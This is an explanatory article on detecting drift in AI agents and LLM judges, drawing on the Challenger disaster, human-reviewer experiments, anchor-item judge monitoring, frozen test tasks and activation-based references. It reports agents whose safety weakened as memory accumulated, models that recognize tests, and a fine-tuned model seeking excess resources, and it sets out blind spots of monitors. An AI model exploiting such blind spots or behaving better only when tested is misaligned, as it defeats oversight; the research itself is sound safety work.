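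The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident as a case of misconduct. The Commission's account suggested that managers under pressure had broken rules and taken a chance. Vaughan gave up this hypothesis after 13 months, as she describes in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), an article about the research for her 1996 book on the launch decision. She had checked three of the most controversial apparent rule violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three actions complied with them.

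The waivers are her clearest example. Members of the Commission took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after an extra engineering review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, also appeared in the charts for other shuttle components, because before each launch NASA required engineers to judge whether every part's remaining risks were acceptable. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the charts that justified earlier flights.

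Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. In her account, engineers and managers together came to understand their situation in a way that let them continue as if nothing were wrong while they kept seeing evidence that something was. Engineers first treated each new kind of damage as a sign of danger, then analyzed it, found a cause and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. If the next flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent, and no single step looked reckless to the people who took it.

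Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), gives three causes that worked together. First, the small group responsible for the boosters developed a shared belief that they were safe. Damage appeared gradually, often seemed to have a local cause, and was absent on some flights, so the group rarely got a clear signal. Second, in what she calls the culture of production, engineers expected to work within a budget and a schedule, and following every procedure reassured them that their conclusions were sound. The third cause was structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's size and division hide problems even when nobody is concealing them. Senior officials relied on a shortened version of the booster group's own analysis.

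On this account, nobody knowingly gambled, which contradicts Feynman's comparison of the flights to Russian roulette. But his point about evidence doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Feynman reports that NASA's management put the risk of disaster at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. If the risk was the same on every flight, 24 flights without a disaster rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 12%. That record was far too short to support the managers' figure.

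### Does "mistake" excuse too much?

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, the philosopher Robert Allinson (1998) rejects Vaughan's conclusion that the accident was a mistake, arguing that the word makes a series of choices sound like a mishap. NASA chose Thiokol although its proposal ranked last of four for design. It also cut spending on safety and didn't tell the crew about the seals. Allinson considers following the rules a poor defense because an emergency can require people to break them. Senior managers testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known of the engineers' opposition, and the middle managers could have told them. He also argues that Vaughan's own evidence contradicts her, because she describes senior officials deliberately weakening the safety system.

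Vaughan's work contains an answer to Allinson, though she didn't write it as a reply. She acknowledges the pressure to launch but argues that it affected people before they began to weigh risks, so that flying with a known flaw seemed like ordinary engineering. She also accepts that punishing those responsible can be appropriate, but expects their successors to behave the same way if the organization doesn't change.

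The answer works better as an explanation of how the standard moved than as a judgment of the people who moved it, because someone who follows a procedure sincerely and someone who uses it as cover leave the same paperwork. Her claim that nobody broke any rules also seems to conflict with one of the Commission's findings. NASA required launch constraints to be reported to the shuttle program's managers at the Johnson Space Center, and this one apparently never was. It is probably safer to say that the people involved largely followed procedure.

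NASA lost a second shuttle in a similar way. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven crew members. The original requirements did not allow debris to strike the shuttle, but foam had done so since the early flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between missions. Vaughan discusses the similar decision process behind this accident in a new preface to *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015). The pattern returned after a presidential inquiry and a redesigned joint, which supports her view that replacing a part or a manager leaves the process in place.

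### How far the comparison with a monitor holds

The comparison between NASA and a rolling baseline rests on three premises, and a purely statistical monitor satisfies only two of them.

In both cases, past departures become part of the standard. At NASA, somebody had to analyze the damage, write a justification and sign it, while a rolling monitor adds yesterday's reading automatically. NASA's experience base recorded the worst damage that a shuttle had survived, so it could only widen, whereas a rolling average can fall again after the departures stop. If the refund agent skipped its second check on 30% of refunds for two months and then went back to 2%, a 28-day baseline would be back at 2% four weeks later, but under NASA's approach 30% would remain a precedent.

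NASA also treated the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. This part of the analogy doesn't apply to an ordinary rolling monitor, which doesn't use outcomes. Even if duplicate refunds lost the shop a lot of money on Tuesday, Tuesday's share of skipped checks would still enter the baseline. A monitor that includes only successful runs in its reference, like Naagarajan and Streif's, does use outcomes, so it is closer to NASA's error.

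The remaining premise, that nobody compares the present with the original standard, fits the monitor better than it fits NASA. A rolling monitor can't make the comparison once the early readings have left its window, but in NASA's case several people did. Robert Ebeling, who managed the ignition system at Thiokol, told the Commission that an O-ring should never be exposed to the heat of such a motor and that he had wanted to stop shipping boosters until someone fixed the problem. He admitted that he had said so, but "not to the right people".

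The rest of Vaughan's explanation doesn't apply to the monitor itself. A rolling baseline absorbs slow change even without rationalization, production pressure or a shared culture. A fixed reference would prevent this, but better training for the shop's staff would not.

The same remedy would not have been enough at NASA, which already had a fixed reference. The design allowed no erosion, the program's rules required a backup, and the 1980 letter specified when a constraint could be lifted. Unlike the refund shop, NASA also received frequent warnings, from the first eroded ring to the engineers' objections the night before the launch, and people found a reason to continue after each one.

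Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's term to AI in an essay in December 2025. His subject is organizations that grow used to trusting unreliable AI systems. A company lets an agent act on its own, nothing goes wrong, and the company takes this as a reason to supervise it less. That is close to what happened at NASA, since people draw the conclusion and the lack of an accident persuades them. It is a different loop from a monitor's moving window, and either can occur without the other. The refund shop could have a perfect fixed baseline and still stop reading its alarms after a quiet year. (Whether a single person watching a slow change would adjust in the same way is a matter for experiments.)

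### Who may waive a fixed reference

The shop needs rules for exceptions as well as a fixed limit, because people can reinterpret the limit. Suppose it has adopted the weekly limit of 5% on skipped checks, and one week the agent skips 8%. There may be a good reason to let the agent continue, such as a broken connection to the payment system during a holiday sale.

At NASA, Mulloy imposed the launch constraint, waived it and was also responsible for having the boosters ready. This suggests that the shop should leave decisions about exceptions to someone who isn't responsible for getting refunds processed. That person should tell whoever would bear the loss about any exception. The agent, and any program it can influence, should have no power to grant one.

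The waiver should also compare the agent with the original 5% limit, because comparing it with the last accepted week would recreate the rolling baseline. If the figure is 8% one week and 10% the next, the second waiver should record an excess of 5 percentage points, not 2. The limit should stay at 5% while the waiver is in force, and the waiver should expire on a fixed date even if the ticket is still open. If the shop decides to accept 10% permanently, it should change the limit openly and explain why, so that later readers can tell a new policy from a series of exceptions.

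Such rules can also become routine. NASA required several levels of review and signatures for its waivers, and Vaughan found that completing the procedure made people more confident that the boosters were safe. The shop could guard against this by limiting how many times it can renew a waiver. After two renewals, for instance, it would have to repair the agent, change the policy or stop the automatic refunds. NASA had no such limit, so Mulloy could waive the same constraint six times while the repair was still in development.

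## Experiments on whether human watchers accept slow change

The refund shop could have a person review the agent's work instead of using a rolling baseline. A person can remember the original rule for months, but may still judge each refund against the ones they have just read, and so miss a slow decline too. We can't tell from the Challenger history whether a lone reviewer would do this, because the people involved worked as a group, on a schedule, and argued over damage that many of them had noticed. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can show one person a series of cases and vary only how the cases change from one to the next.

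### Estimates that rose by 40 cents a round

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, ran the experiment that most resembles a rolling baseline. In each of 16 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, along with an estimate of the amount. They could reject the estimate or approve it by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

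For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14. In the last six rounds, both groups judged identical estimates, all about 40% too high. The table shows how often each group approved these estimates.

| Study | People | Pay for the person approving | Gradual rise | Sudden jump |
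|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | More for approving, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (only two of the six rounds) | 74 | Same as Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | Same as Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

In Study 1, participants could profit on average from approving an estimate they knew was false. The approver earned 4% of the estimate, or 56 cents on $14. A computer checked one approval in ten and fined the approver $5 if the estimate was too far off, an average cost of 50 cents. Rejecting the estimate paid nothing. Studies 3 and 4 removed the reward for approval, and the gradual group still approved more.

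In Study 2, participants also made their own estimates after round 12 and were paid for accuracy. People who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and people who had seen the jump guessed $10.23. So the gradual group's own estimate of the jar's contents had moved a little over a quarter of the way toward $14.

Gino and Bazerman's explanation is that people judge new actions against past ones, so a small step from something they have accepted also looks acceptable. This is close to a rolling baseline.

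Even taken at face value, these numbers don't isolate the effect of gradual change. The rising estimates passed the 10% limit in round 4, so by round 11 the gradual group had judged seven false estimates and the sudden-jump group had judged none. Repetition alone seems to have made people more lenient. In Study 1, approvals in the sudden-jump group rose from 3% in round 11 to 37% in round 16. After judging five earlier false estimates, that group was approving more often than the gradual group had in round 11 (26%). Study 3 shows the same pattern, but Study 4 shows the opposite.

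The comparison is rough, because the gradual group's approvals then jumped from 26% to 61% in a single round, although the estimate was a cent lower. A slowly shifting standard wouldn't produce such a jump. Perhaps people relaxed once the estimates stopped rising.

### Bazerman withdraws his support

In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Francesca Gino report who collected the data. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original result. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he never had access to the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the published results. FORRT's replication registry page for the *Journal of Experimental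 Social Psychology* lists one failed replication of the paper, probably the same one.

*Data Falsificada (Part 4)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) completed a series of posts on the research blog Data Colada that presented evidence of fraud in four other papers Gino co-authored. Gino denies committing fraud. The posts make it harder to rely on the penny-jar data, which the paper's other author has never seen, but they are not evidence that anyone altered it.

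In the statement, Bazerman didn't say which study the team repeated, how many people took part or how large a difference they found. The effect published for Study 1 was large, about 0.86 standard deviations, and a replication with just over 20 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Unless the replication was very small, it would probably have detected a real effect of that size. A weaker effect could still exist, so the failed replication doesn't prove that people notice a gradual change as readily as a sudden one.

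### Auditors and a first small violation

A test with professionals did not support the idea either. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, studied executives who might break a minor rule, harmless to investors, before deciding whether to misreport earnings. Auditors then evaluated these decisions, and they judged misreporting the same whether or not it followed a smaller violation.

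The auditors were no less worried when a small violation came first, which is evidence against the idea that a slippery slope makes watchers tolerant. But a small violation might also be a warning sign, in which case auditors who gave it no weight missed something. One minor violation followed by a serious one is also much less gradual than ten steps of 40 cents, so the result is weak evidence about how watchers respond to a decline over months.

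The auditors did react to the chief financial officer's manner, seeing a higher risk of fraud when the officer set a negative tone. But executives in the same study were willing to misreport under an officer who was kind to employees and relaxed about earnings, so the auditors were relying on a misleading cue. A reviewer who trusts an agent because its explanations are courteous could make a similar mistake.

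### Purple dots that became blue

There is better evidence that people's standards shift when the mix of cases changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colors ranged from very purple to very blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue side of the range. That share then fell in steps to 6% for some students and stayed at 50% for the others.

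When blue dots became rare, students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This happened with the ambiguous colors in the middle of the range. Students who kept seeing blue dots half the time judged colors the same way at the beginning and the end.

The effect was hard to remove. It appeared among 39 students even though the researchers told those in the changing group that blue dots would become less common. In another experiment, with 91 students, the researchers asked some to judge the same color the same way throughout. They gave others the same request and offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent. Together, the request and the bonus reduced the effect by about 30% on the statistical model's scale. With the request alone, the effect was larger than with no request.

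The speed of the change made no detectable difference in a group of 37 students. Some saw the share of blue dots fall gradually and others saw it drop at once from 50% to 6%, but their judgments shifted by about the same amount. If people's standards follow the recent mix of cases, a slow change may not be especially dangerous and may only give those standards more time to shift before anyone checks.

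Harder judgments shifted in the same way. People shown fewer threatening faces began to see neutral faces as threatening. People who reviewed 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous proposals once clearly unethical ones had become rare.

In all these cases the watchers became stricter, which is the opposite of the tolerance that Gino and Bazerman reported. At the refund shop, this could happen after a successful repair made careless refunds rare. A reviewer might start to object to refunds with slightly thin notes and conclude that the agent was as bad as ever.

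An agent that is getting worse changes the mix in the other direction. Levari and colleagues also tested this by raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and people then called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. By analogy, a reviewer who sees more and more careless refunds may start to approve borderline ones that would have bothered them at first. A rolling baseline fails in the same way, but the evidence that people do so when the share rises is one experiment with 22 students judging colors. Code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* approved more over time, which may be an example from real work, though the code could also have improved.

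### Reviewers who learn whether they were right

People who search for rare things usually make the opposite error. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that many studies have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage check, searchers missed many more guns and knives when these appeared in 2% of bags than when they appeared in 50%.

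Lyu and colleagues suspected that the difference came from feedback, since Levari's participants never learned whether their answers were correct. They asked people to judge the blue and purple dots in two sessions of 600 dots each, one with feedback after every answer and one without, and analyzed results from 51 participants. In each session, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue after the drop. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue across the whole color range.

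| Share of blue dots | Feedback | Change in what people called blue | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell from 50% to 6% | No | More | Levari and colleagues |
| Rose from 6% to 50% | No | Less | Levari and colleagues |
| Fell from 50% to 10% | No | More | Lyu and colleagues |
| Fell from 50% to 10% | Yes | Less | Lyu and colleagues |

People could tell the colors apart about equally well before and after the drop. Only the point at which they said "blue" had moved.

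Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people pay attention to. Without feedback, a person can notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and may make up for it by saying it more. With feedback, the person also learns about mistakes. When blue dots are rare, a larger share of those mistakes are false alarms, so the person becomes more cautious about saying "blue". Someone who tries to keep their share of "blue" answers constant is acting roughly like a rolling monitor, whose chance of an alarm returns to its usual rate after a lasting change.

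A second experiment replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, and feedback again made people more cautious. In the session without feedback, people widened their definition of "rounded" when rounded shapes became rare, but only if they did that session first. Those who had just finished the session with feedback seem to have carried over the caution they had learned.

A reviewer at the shop would probably be told when a colleague finds nothing wrong with a refund they flagged, but nobody might ever discover a bad refund they passed. Neither experiment tested such one-sided feedback, but on Lyu and colleagues' explanation it should lead reviewers to pass more refunds. The shop could correct this by also checking a random sample of passed refunds and telling the reviewer about any bad ones.

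### Harm that chance prevented

A reviewer may also relax because nothing bad has happened, as NASA's managers did when damaged seals kept holding. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) call an event a near miss if chance helped prevent a failure. They argue that people count near misses as successes and so feel safer, and they distinguish this feeling from the calculable statistical risk.

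In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, both groups saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses, as the screens in their supplement show. The failure data therefore can't explain a difference between the groups' choices.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) went on to use scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risk. A near miss can also prompt people to act if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Two of the three researchers had run the earlier experiments, so these results extend the finding but are not an independent replication.

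Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. If nobody knows how dangerous something is, each harmless outcome is some evidence that the danger is low. People go wrong when they give that evidence too much weight.

Suppose the refund shop is unsure whether a skipped second check leads to a duplicate payment once in 200 times or once in 2,000. After 100 skipped checks, the chance of seeing no duplicates is 61% if the higher rate is true and 95% if the lower one is. Seeing none should therefore raise the odds of the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.6. A reviewer who first thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 39%.

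In a related finding about luck, Gino, Shu and Bazerman (2010) reported that a chance outcome changes how ethical a decision seems to an observer. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) repeated one of those studies in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, and their main preregistered analysis did not confirm the result. This doesn't refute the near-miss experiments, which measured how much risk people accept, not how they rate someone's ethics, but it makes an independent replication of the near-miss effect more desirable.

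### What to ask a reviewer

The popular claim that watchers reliably overlook gradual misconduct has lost its main experimental support. The dot experiments support the more general claim that people judge borderline cases by what they have recently seen, and that the direction in which their judgments shift depends on the mix of cases and the feedback. Both research teams made their data public. The participants judged colors, shapes, faces and short proposals in single sittings, and nobody knows how large the shift would be in someone who reviewed refunds for a year.

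A person is therefore not a fixed reference just because they know the rule. Telling the reviewer to be consistent is unlikely to be enough, since it didn't work for the students with the dots. (An LLM judge in the reviewer's place may also be influenced by its own earlier scores.)

The wording of the question could matter more. "Does this refund look careless?" has many borderline cases, and people's answers moved on borderline cases when they got no feedback. Asking "Did the agent check for an earlier refund?" would leave almost no borderline cases. A tired reviewer might still miss a skipped check, as people searching luggage miss rare weapons, but a program can count skipped checks. The shop could then reserve its reviewer for questions that need judgment, such as whether the agent was right to refuse a customer whose parcel arrived damaged. It could also keep some early cases with agreed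 answers and show them to the reviewer again later.

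## Frozen test items that show whether the agent or its judge has changed

A team can use early cases with agreed answers to check both human reviewers and LLM judges. Suppose the refund shop has a judge score each of the agent's replies from 0 to 1 for how well it follows the refund policy, and the average falls from 0.80 to 0.70 in a week. The agent may have become worse. But the judge is also a model, usually run by another company, which may have switched to a new version without telling anyone. The live scores look the same in either case, and if the shop guesses wrong, it either tries to fix an agent that works or ignores one that is failing.

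Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two cases with anchor items, which are stored replies with stored human scores.

### Betting on the anchors

People score the anchors before monitoring begins. After that, the current judge rescores one anchor, picked at random, after every few live items. Li's main setup had 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five live items. Each rescoring gives a gap between judge and human:

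*g* = (*y* − *h* + 1)/2.

Here *y* is the judge's new score and *h* is the frozen human score, both between 0 and 1. The gap is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and lower when the judge's score is below the human one. The monitor compares this gap with *g*₀, the original judge's average gap over all the anchors, so a judge that has always scored slightly higher than people doesn't trigger an alarm.

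Only the judge can move the anchors, because nothing the agent does today changes an old reply or the score that people gave it.

To decide when the gaps have moved too far, the monitor places imaginary bets. It starts with one unit of money and bets on each anchor that the judge has become harsher, which multiplies the money by

1 + *λ*(*g*₀ − *g*).

The stake *λ* may depend only on earlier anchors. A second bet tests whether the judge has become more lenient, and each scoring criterion has its own pair of bets. If the judge hasn't changed, the game is fair, and each bet's money has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units. Five criteria require ten bets, so raising an alarm when any bet reaches 100 units keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%, however long the monitor runs.

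Suppose the judge and the human raters originally agreed on average, and a new judge scores every anchor 0.25 lower. The gap then falls by 0.125. With a stake of 2, the money grows by 25% at each anchor and passes 100 units at the 21st anchor, after about 105 live items. When Li tested an artificial change of this size, with noise, the typical delay was 120 items.

A separate monitor uses a betting test to detect falling live scores. If neither this monitor nor the anchor monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none". If the live monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor doesn't raise one within a set number of further items, the verdict is "system", meaning the agent or other product under test. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before that wait ends, or without a live alarm, the verdict is "judge", even if the agent has also declined, because the live scores came from a judge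 that has changed.

### Two real changes of judge

Li simulated streams of 1,200 items from two sets of human-rated texts, with the change coming after item 300. In one test, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07. In another, the judge model stayed the same but got a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on assistant replies and by 0.10 to 0.23 on summaries. The table shows how often the verdict was "judge" with a wait of 300 items.

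| Change | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Li gives the last result as 240 of 240, but the detailed results list only 120 runs.

The 60 out of 60 is less impressive than it looks. The live monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly have produced a "system" verdict. In another comparison, Li reports a detection rate of 97% for the same change, probably because two of the 60 alarms were false alarms raised before the change that happened to give the right answer. In all ten misses on summaries, the verdict was "none".

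The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowered the live scores, as a failing agent would. In half of those runs the simulated product also got worse, and Li counts the verdict "judge" as correct there. A company that received this verdict would still have to check whether its agent had also got worse.

In all ten errors, the live monitor raised its alarm more than 300 items before the anchors did. With a wait of only 50 items, there were 29 errors. Using too few anchors did more harm. With 50 anchors, one rescoring for every 20 items and the 50-item wait, the verdict was wrongly "system" in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed, by the artificial 0.25. That is arguably worse than having no anchors, because a team without them knows it can't tell whether the agent or the judge has changed.

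### False alarms from testing too often

Li also ran a z-test on a rolling window of recent gaps, repeating it at the 5% level whenever a new gap arrived. The paper calls this the industry default. On assistant replies, the test raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

The alarms came from repeated testing, which is a different fault from reference contamination. Those streams contained no drift to absorb, and the test compared a moving window of recent readings with a fixed baseline. A single test at the 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, and 27 independent tests have a 75% chance of at least one. Each stream had about 240 anchor readings, though the tests are far from independent because their windows overlap. The refund shop's daily monitor has a milder form of the same fault. At one false alarm in 300 days, a steady agent has about a 70% chance of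 triggering it at least once in a year.

The two faults need separate fixes. A betting test would still miss a slow decline if someone kept updating *g*₀ with recent readings. A z-test would still raise false alarms if someone ran it often enough, even with a perfect frozen baseline. Li's betting test had a false-alarm rate of 3%. A method related to CUSUM, which Li calibrated on 60 streams without drift, had a false-alarm rate of 8% but detected the new model version in only 8% of runs on assistant replies.

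### A new judge may rank items differently

Once the shop knows that the judge has changed, it often can't correct the new scores just by adding back the average difference. Zhang and Yang (2026) show why in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same research proposals.

The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation, fairly evenly across weak and strong proposals. The new Gemma judge was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals but more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were not in the old judge's top 30%. Some of that turnover was noise, since the old Mistral judge was inconsistent too. Zhang and Yang estimate that changing versions produced 14 percentage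 points more turnover than rerunning the same version.

A correction that adds to or rescales the old score uses only that score. If two refund replies both scored 0.7 under the old judge and now score 0.8 and 0.5, no such correction can turn 0.7 into both numbers. For Qwen and Gemma, the best straight-line correction accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. The shop would have to rescore its old replies with the new judge, which is possible only if it kept them. For a judge like the new Mistral, rescoring wouldn't help either, because nearly every reply would get the same score.

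Zhang and Yang propose auditing a new judge with about 200 calls on anchors before it goes into use. The audit checks first for scores bunched on one value, then for a changed order, and last for a simple shift, the only one of these problems that a correction can fix. Anchors can give a misleading estimate of the shift's size. On specially constructed anchors, the new Gemma judge looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter, but on the wider pool the difference was 0.11 and may have been due to chance.

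The Gemma result also suggests a gap in Li's method, which tests only the average. If a new judge scores weak replies lower and strong ones higher, the changes could cancel out across a mixed set of anchors. If the agent's live replies were mostly weak, their scores would fall while the anchors' average barely changed, and the verdict would wrongly be "system". The shop could run separate bets for weak and strong anchors, but it would need more anchors to detect a change as quickly.

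### Earlier scores in the judge's context

A judge's scores can also shift while its version and scoring prompt stay the same, if its input includes earlier scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. ("Anchoring" here is the psychologists' term for the pull of a number seen earlier, and is unrelated to anchor items.) In one condition, the input also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from scores below the pass mark of 4.

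Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score dropped by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's dropped by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 real business messages that an earlier classifier had mislabeled. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did.

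Telling the judge to ignore the earlier scores helped on the business messages but didn't reduce the effect on numerical scores in the one case tested. The obvious remedy is to leave the scores out. All the random scores were low, so we can't tell from this experiment whether high ones would raise a judge's scores. If they do, a judge that sees its own recent scores for the refund agent would have something like a rolling baseline in its context.

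The shop should also present anchors to the judge exactly as it presents live replies. If the judge sees live replies after a list of earlier scores but sees anchors without one, the anchors can't show whether the list affects its scores.

### Running the agent again on the same tasks

To test the agent instead of the judge, the shop can freeze the tasks. It might keep 100 old refund requests and run the agent on them every month. Staff would first check the correct decision for each request, because the agent's own early decisions may have been wrong. A program can then compare the agent's new decisions with the checked ones, so this test needs no judge.

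*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to work out how small a drift such a test can detect. Kaplan first ran each model twice on the same questions to measure how much the results differ when nothing has changed. The smallest drift the test detects four times out of five is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six wordings each, that was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models. By the same rule, if the refund agent decides 95% of requests correctly and its errors are independent, comparing two runs of 100 requests can reveal a drop of about 9 points, and comparing two runs of 400 can reveal a drop of about 4.

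Kaplan used an LLM judge and argues that its biases mostly cancel if they are the same before and after the change. Anchor items are a way to check whether the biases stayed the same.

The agent's settings during testing have to match those in live use. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would seek more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning on, its rate of acceptable answers was only 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on good advice, a difference that could be due to chance. With reasoning off, the difference was 30.4 points. If the shop later turns reasoning down to save money, its earlier test results no longer apply.

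### A fresh copy has no memory

The easiest way to run the frozen requests is to start a new copy of the agent with an empty memory. This tests the model, the prompt and the tools, but it can't detect a fault stored in the live agent's memory. For example, the live agent's notes might say that regular customers rarely need an order check. The new copy doesn't have those notes, so it will check every order.

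*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it had built up a memory of past work. Its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In a second setup, several models behaved unsafely only when they had a memory of past tasks, so a test of fresh copies would have passed all of them. Copying only part of the memory isn't safe either, since *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* found that a small share of biased memories can cause nearly the full effect.

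The alternative is to copy the agent with its current memory and history, run the frozen tasks on the copy, and then delete the copy. The live agent keeps working and does not learn the test items.

Researchers have tried parts of this. Ding and colleagues asked copies of this kind their unrelated questions. They tested one coding session on 23 models, and the manner of 17 shifted by at least 0.30 points on the scale from 0 to 3. They copied the conversation but not a long-term memory, and the session came from a Claude model, so most of the models were continuing another model's work. *SKILL.nb* (2026) restored a stored memory before each task and discarded any updates afterward. It did this to test whether knowledge gained on one version of the software platform GitLab still helped on later ones. On one later version, its own agent succeeded on 111 of 180 tasks with the old knowledge and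 110 without it.

The shop could run the frozen requests on both kinds of copy and compare each kind's results with its own earlier ones. This is an inference from these studies, none of which monitored a working agent for months.

| Fresh copy | Copy of current state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No drift on these tasks |
| Unchanged | Worse | A fault in memory or history |
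| Worse | Worse | A change in the model, prompt or tools, perhaps with a memory fault too |
| Worse | Unchanged | Memory is making up for a change elsewhere |

If memory is the problem, the shop still has to find the faulty entry. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) restore an agent's state just before an action and run it forward twice, once with the original memories and once with one memory rewritten to remove the suspect part. A difference between the runs points to that memory. Doing a rerun for each memory is too slow during live work, so they train a smaller model to predict the results. They designed the method for harmful or misleading memories, but the same comparison should work for a bad habit the agent taught itself.

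A copy must include everything the agent depends on. In an example from *Returning to Development States* (2026), new coding agents had to finish a half-completed task. Those that received only the saved code changes failed all five attempts, while those that received the whole machine, including its database, succeeded in four. For the refund agent, the copy needs the order records but must not send real money. Copying an outside service is harder. According to *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and branching agents' environments, branches can be kept apart on a remote service only if the service supports this. The shop would probably need a simulated payment system, and the test would then not detect faults in the real one.

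### What frozen items miss

Frozen tasks can detect drift only in the kinds of work they include. If none of the 100 requests involves a gift card, the agent could start approving every gift-card refund without changing its test result. Anchors for the judge have the same limit. Li's method pools all topics, so it has less power to detect a judge that has changed on only one.

Test items also go out of date. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, some of the agreed decisions become wrong, and a correct agent will appear to have drifted until someone replaces those decisions. Later models may also have seen published items in training. In Zhang and Yang's tests, the old Qwen judge recognized 12% of the proposals and the new one 29%.

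An agent may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, and the newest closed models did best within each company's range. This measures whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they act on it. Kaplan found no less drift on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. That is mildly reassuring, but the models were small and had no obvious reason to hide anything.

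Requests from the shop's own records should be harder to recognize as tests than benchmark questions, and using a copy of the agent that has its real history should make the setting more convincing. But an order from last March may look odd to an agent whose memory runs to December. The shop could update the dates, but would then have to check that the agreed decision still holds.

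## A fixed direction in a model's activations as a reference

A frozen test measures an agent's behavior only when someone runs the test. Anyone with access to the model's internals can also read its activations during every live answer and compare them with a reference fixed in advance. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) builds such a reference to measure how far a chat model moves from the Assistant, the helpful character it plays by default.

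### From two sets of answers to a direction

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes each one through a series of layers. At each layer, the activations for one token are a list of several thousand numbers. These numbers work like the coordinates of a point, and the difference between two points gives a direction.

Chen and colleagues used such directions to measure character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their method, summarized in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts from a plain-language description of the trait. For flattery, a language model would write some instructions to flatter the user and others not to. The model under study answers the same questions under both sets of instructions, and an LLM judge scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The researchers average the activations for each set of answers and subtract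 one average from the other. According to Lu and colleagues, the resulting vectors can be used to detect changes in character after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) adds that they can be used to identify the training data that will bring out a trait.

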